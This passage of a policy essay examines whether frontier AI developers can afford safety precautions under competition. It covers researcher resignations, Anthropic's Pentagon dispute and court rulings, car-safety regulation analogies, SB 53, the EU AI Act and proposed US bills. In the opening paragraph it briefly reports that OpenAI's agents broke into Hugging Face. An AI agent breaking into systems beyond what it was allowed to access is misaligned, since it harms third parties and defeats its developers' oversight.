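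Embedded evaluators are the clearest case of fast imitation. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September and asked governments to require the same of other developers, and Altman made a similar promise within the month. But OpenAI would have been under pressure to act even if Anthropic had done nothing. Its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI development. OpenAI also did less than Altman had promised, as one would expect if the least demanding part of a practice spreads most easily.

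Loopholes in safety policies have spread too. In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception that would let it relax its safeguards if rivals were careless, and within six months Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both published similar ones. It seems unlikely that recruits asked for these exceptions.

Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread, and judged in May that capabilities were spreading faster. Meta's safety framework came 17 months after Anthropic's, while the best downloadable models are now about three months behind the best closed ones, which supports that judgment.

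### If rivals copy, and if they don't

Suppose a precaution costs $100 million a year, and the only developer taking it saves $150 million a year by hiring better staff at lower pay. That developer gains $50 million a year until its rivals adopt the precaution too. Once they all have, recruits no longer have a reason to prefer the first developer, and every company pays the $100 million a year.

Now suppose the staff savings are only $60 million. The careful developer loses $40 million a year and stays at a disadvantage for as long as it keeps the precaution, because its rivals have no reason to copy it. Even a precaution that pays for itself gives only a temporary advantage, since rivals do have a reason to copy that.

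Being copied is a much better outcome. The first developer no longer stands out, but its rivals now bear the same costs, and the public is safer. If every company's costs have risen by the same amount, prices can rise to cover some of the increase. But a developer that attracts staff by being different then has to find another precaution, and the affordable ones will run out first.

A rival can also copy the appearance of a precaution. If an imitation costs $20 million and recruits can't tell the difference, the careful developer loses its staff savings but still spends $80 million more than its rival. Honest sellers in Akerlof's used-car market had the same problem. AI developers have one protection that those sellers lacked, because researchers know people at other companies. A candidate choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI can ask a friend what the evaluators are really allowed to see.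 That protection depends on employees feeling free to answer, which OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made less likely.

### The people who left

Until 2026, departing researchers directed most of their public criticism at OpenAI. Then, in February of that year, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, unable to reconcile his work there with his values, shortly before the company published its weaker safety policy. In *The world is in peril*, Müller (2026) describes Sharma as Anthropic's head of AI safety.

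Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up that money makes his sincerity easier to believe. But he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore good evidence of how the race feels to someone inside the company, but it does little to show that Anthropic had broken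 its word.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

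This points to a weakness in relying on staff to keep a developer careful. People who believe that every rival is worse have little reason to leave when their own company lowers its standards, as long as it stays slightly better than the others. Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues had more or less accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. A shared purpose can keep such people at a company even as it weakens its commitments considerably. Anthropic dropped its most important promise in February and continued to hire rapidly.

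David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on October 3, he argued that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that releasing models and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". He thinks those failures are growing as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Simon interviewed Robinson for NPR a week after the essay, in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

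Robinson's case also shows that outsiders can infer little about how careful a company is from the fact that it has adopted a safety practice. OpenAI was early to publish long safety reports, but Robinson, who was in charge of them, came to think that the company wasn't nearly careful enough.

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside these companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than the public. His nonprofit, LawZero, could use people who leave. It is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed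 more than $200 million to it.

If many people took his advice, the developers they left might become less careful. Suppose 50 of a company's 200 researchers would resign if it broke a certain promise. The prospect of losing a quarter of its researchers is a strong reason to keep the promise. If those 50 leave now, the company suffers the loss once, replaces them with people who mind less, and can later break the promise with almost no resignations. But the threat of resignation works only if managers believe it, and they have less reason to believe it each time the company weakens a promise and nearly everyone stays.

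In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) says competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an accident as bad as the Hugging Face one partly by luck. Benton was leaving to join METR. An evaluator who used to work on Anthropic's safety team will know where to look, but may also have to judge friends' work.

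## Governments as customers and as rule-makers

A government has powers over a developer that the developer's staff and ordinary customers lack. It can stop buying from the developer and tell its own suppliers to stop too, or it can require a precaution by law, so that careless rivals also have to pay for it. American carmakers, for example, first tried to use safety as a selling point, and were later required by law to provide it.

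### Safety as an optional extra

Ford advertised its 1956 cars largely on safety. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel meant to shield the driver's chest in a crash, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and people in Detroit joked that Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, was selling safety instead of cars.

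The joke was probably unfair, since Chevrolet often outsold Ford anyway and many buyers did order the safety options, but carmakers concluded that safety didn't sell.

General Motors did worse with air bags. It prepared to make about 100,000 a year and offered them on some of its larger cars from 1974 to 1976, but sold only about 10,000 in all. Most drivers never have a crash bad enough to find out whether an air bag works, so these early buyers had to trust the company's claim that it would.

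Two decades later, *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) found that people had become much more willing to pay for air bags as they learned about them, and argued that the market was by then working well. The government may deserve some of the credit. From the late 1980s, federal rules required new cars to have either air bags or automatic seat belts, which put many more air bags on the road for people to hear about. Congress then made air bags compulsory by the late 1990s.

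Volvo shows what can happen to a company known for safety once its rivals catch up. It introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, let other carmakers use the patent for free, and marketed its cars on safety for decades. By the 2000s, regulation and published crash tests had made other cars much safer. Ford bought Volvo's car business for about $6.5 billion in 1999 and agreed to sell it to the Chinese carmaker Geely for $1.8 billion in 2010. The financial crisis explains some of the fall in price, and Volvo recovered under Geely, selling more than 700,000 cars in 2023, over twice as many as in 2009. By then it had new designs and better access to Chinese buyers as well as its reputation for safety.

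Seat belts and air bags mainly protect the people in the car, yet it still took a law to put them in every car. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes for everybody else, became common on American cars in 1975 because of federal pollution limits, and hardly any drivers had been asking for them. Screening for bioweapons work is more like the converter, because it mainly protects people other than the customer.

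### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a contract term limiting how the military could use Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the department use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

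That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

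The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the official handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei a draft contract and said he thought they were "very close here".

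### The government's argument

In a memo supporting the designation, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception to the two limits. Another of his reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

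In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of vital technology keeping control over lawful military uses. That concern is reasonable, because an army can't easily replace a supplier during a war. It is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help the department do, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the military should have to stop using Claude for its accounts.

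The technical part of the argument was weaker. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it can't see, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The two limits existed only in the contract.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions, including Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, on March 26. She ruled against those actions on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

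The second law, from 2018, covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and challenges under it go to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's view that the designation posed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

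On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion, the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old version forever. The majority counted this as a risk of manipulation, even though it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". It also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

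Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceit and subversion, not at a contractor that openly limits how its product may be used. She also pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling makes caution a greater financial risk for every developer that sells to the military.

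Both decisions can stand because they concern different laws. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced whether it would rehear the case by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch.

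### What the refusal cost

The lost contract was small for Anthropic. It would have paid at most $200 million over two years, a little more than one day's sales at the third-quarter rate.

The threat to Anthropic's other business was far larger. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, many of them afraid of being associated with the company. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 if the full ban stood.

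Nobody knows whether that estimate was right, because Lin suspended the widest measures within a month. The department kept moving away from Claude, and by June it said it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so any losses were small compared with its growth, as was the brief rush of downloads in its favor.

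Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. A hypothetical developer that earned $300 million of its $500 million revenue from the military would have had to accept the terms or lay off much of its staff. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic threatened this protection, because Anthropic would have lost thousands of other customers as well.

In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports. The government later lifted the restrictions, but for a while Anthropic couldn't sell either model. There is no clear evidence that the restrictions were a punishment for Anthropic's views.

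Before its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Axios took the filing to mean that Anthropic didn't plan to change its behavior, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Nolan also lists possible nationalization among the filing's political risks. Even in a document meant to list every danger, it is unusual for a company to tell shareholders that its ethical position may provoke the government.

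### How a rule changes the sums

A law can also remove the disadvantage of being careful. In the invented example where precautions cost $4 per customer, the careful developer earned $40 a year from the 20 customers in 100 who would pay extra. Suppose a law makes every developer take the same precautions, and they all raise their prices by $4.

The careful developer loses its $40, because nobody pays extra for something every model has. But it can now compete for the other 80 customers on equal terms. If the precautions also delay each model, they delay rivals' models equally. The careful developer therefore has no extra cost or lag relative to its rivals, so it can hold its place even if no buyer cares about public safety.

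Whether regulation helps safety-focused developers compete depends on what the law requires and whether anyone enforces it. If a law only requires developers to publish a safety policy, a careless rival has to pay for little more than writing one, and the careful developer is still alone in paying for most of its precautions.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and publish a report on each new frontier model. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

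SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. The developer may still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any important change. Anthropic did roughly that when it rewrote its policy in February. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test its model, and not go ahead if the risk is too high. It must also report to EU officials and, in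 many cases, bring in outside evaluators.

The developer still chooses how much risk to accept, so a careless company could accept a lot. But it has to defend that choice to a regulator that can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

Neither law sets a fixed standard like the one air bags had to meet. Their most useful effect may be to encourage honesty, because employees with legal protection are more likely to expose a secret cutback in safety. That lowers the premium a developer needs to stay honest.

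### Three proposals in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main differences | What it could do for a careful developer |
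|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Subjects rivals to evaluation, but may not make them match its precautions |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Stops a rival from selling first by skipping safety work |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Makes rivals pay for some of the harm they cause, and could slow everyone together |

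The SAFE AI Act would help a careful developer most, but it is the least developed of the three and has only one Republican backer. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, six times as long as a three-month lead, and a developer could release several generations of models in that time.

The liability rule would address a problem that customers can't solve. If an AI agent damaged a stranger's computer system, the stranger could recover the loss from the developer, so every developer would have a financial reason to prevent such damage. Like any liability rule, it would work better for moderate accidents than for catastrophes.

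All three proposals would also give considerable power to the department that restricted Anthropic's models in June. An official who disliked a developer's politics could delay its approval while quickly approving a rival. Clear published standards and a right to a quick appeal would make that harder. Anthropic's experience in court isn't very reassuring about how quick an appeal would be, because it still had no final answer nine months after the designation.

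### Asking to be slowed down

Many people inside frontier developers want the government to act. The letter that employees signed in July asked the government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. In September Amodei called for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed that call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

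Developers can't do all of this by themselves. Amodei noted that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs the government's support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. In November he set out five principles for a federal law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and it would grant wider powers to slow frontier AI development. He still opposes a general pause because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

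A company can sincerely ask for a rule that it won't follow alone. If Anthropic alone stopped for 90 days, it would lose a three-month lead, but it would keep that lead if its rivals had to stop too. Its voluntary six-week delay is some evidence that the request is serious, though the delay is much shorter than the stop it wants the law to require.

Max Tegmark told Axios that the developers had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Nobody can test the second claim, but the timing supports part of his complaint. The companies became much keener on limiting the speed of AI development after their models had begun to do a large share of the research.

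### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to control. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase to describe Amodei's November plan. The suspicion is that a large developer wants expensive rules because smaller competitors can't afford them.

Rules with a fixed cost favor large companies. A $50 million annual audit would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a developer with $50 billion in sales, but half from one with $100 million. Rules against misuse could be even harder on open models, because their developers can't control how people use them. Anthropic would gain if a law drove these cheap competitors off the market.

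Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, argues that Anthropic supports the safety laws it prefers. The company publicly opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Anthropic's record is a little better than this suggests, because after legislators amended SB 1047, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. But Anthropic had asked for many of those amendments, which weakened the bill.

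The details of Amodei's proposals are the best reply to the charge. A company that wanted to protect itself would usually seek one mild federal law that replaced all state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei asking instead for a federal minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and saying that obeying it shouldn't protect a developer from liability. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, strongly agrees with him on both points.

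The rules would also bind Anthropic. Google and OpenAI can afford an audit as easily as Anthropic can, so the plan would do little to remove its main rivals. It might keep out new ones, a drawback lawmakers can reduce by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does.

Anthropic's motives are probably mixed, but they don't determine whether a rule is good. A carmaker that already fitted air bags would have profited from a law requiring them, but the law would have saved just as many lives. It matters more whether Anthropic writes the tests and whether the rule leaves out precautions that Anthropic finds expensive.

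### Rivals in other countries

American car safety law also applied to imports, so Toyota couldn't undercut Ford in the United States by leaving out seat belts. The EU's AI Act works similarly for models offered in Europe. Such a law protects a careful developer's sales where it applies, but not elsewhere.

A national AI safety law protects the public less well than car safety law does. A car without brakes in another country doesn't endanger pedestrians in Ohio, but a foreign AI model could help someone start an epidemic that reaches Ohio within weeks. Congress could ban American businesses from using a Chinese model, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded or stop the developer from training the next one.

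American developers could also lose their lead under a national speed limit. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day waiting period to cause a 126-day delay, which is longer than the gap of about three months between the best downloadable Chinese model and the best closed ones. The real loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if those improved more slowly. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but three months is a small lead.

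Amodei proposes slowing China down as well. He wants the United States to keep its limits on exports to China, and he supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which are meant to restrain China. If these measures worked, American developers could spend more time on safety without losing their lead. But the measures might also persuade China that it is in a race, and make its government less willing to agree to limits of its own.

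He also wants the two countries to cooperate on safety, but admits that each would struggle to check what the other was doing. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could use it to warn each other about a dangerous accident, but not to find out whether the other side's developers had slowed down.
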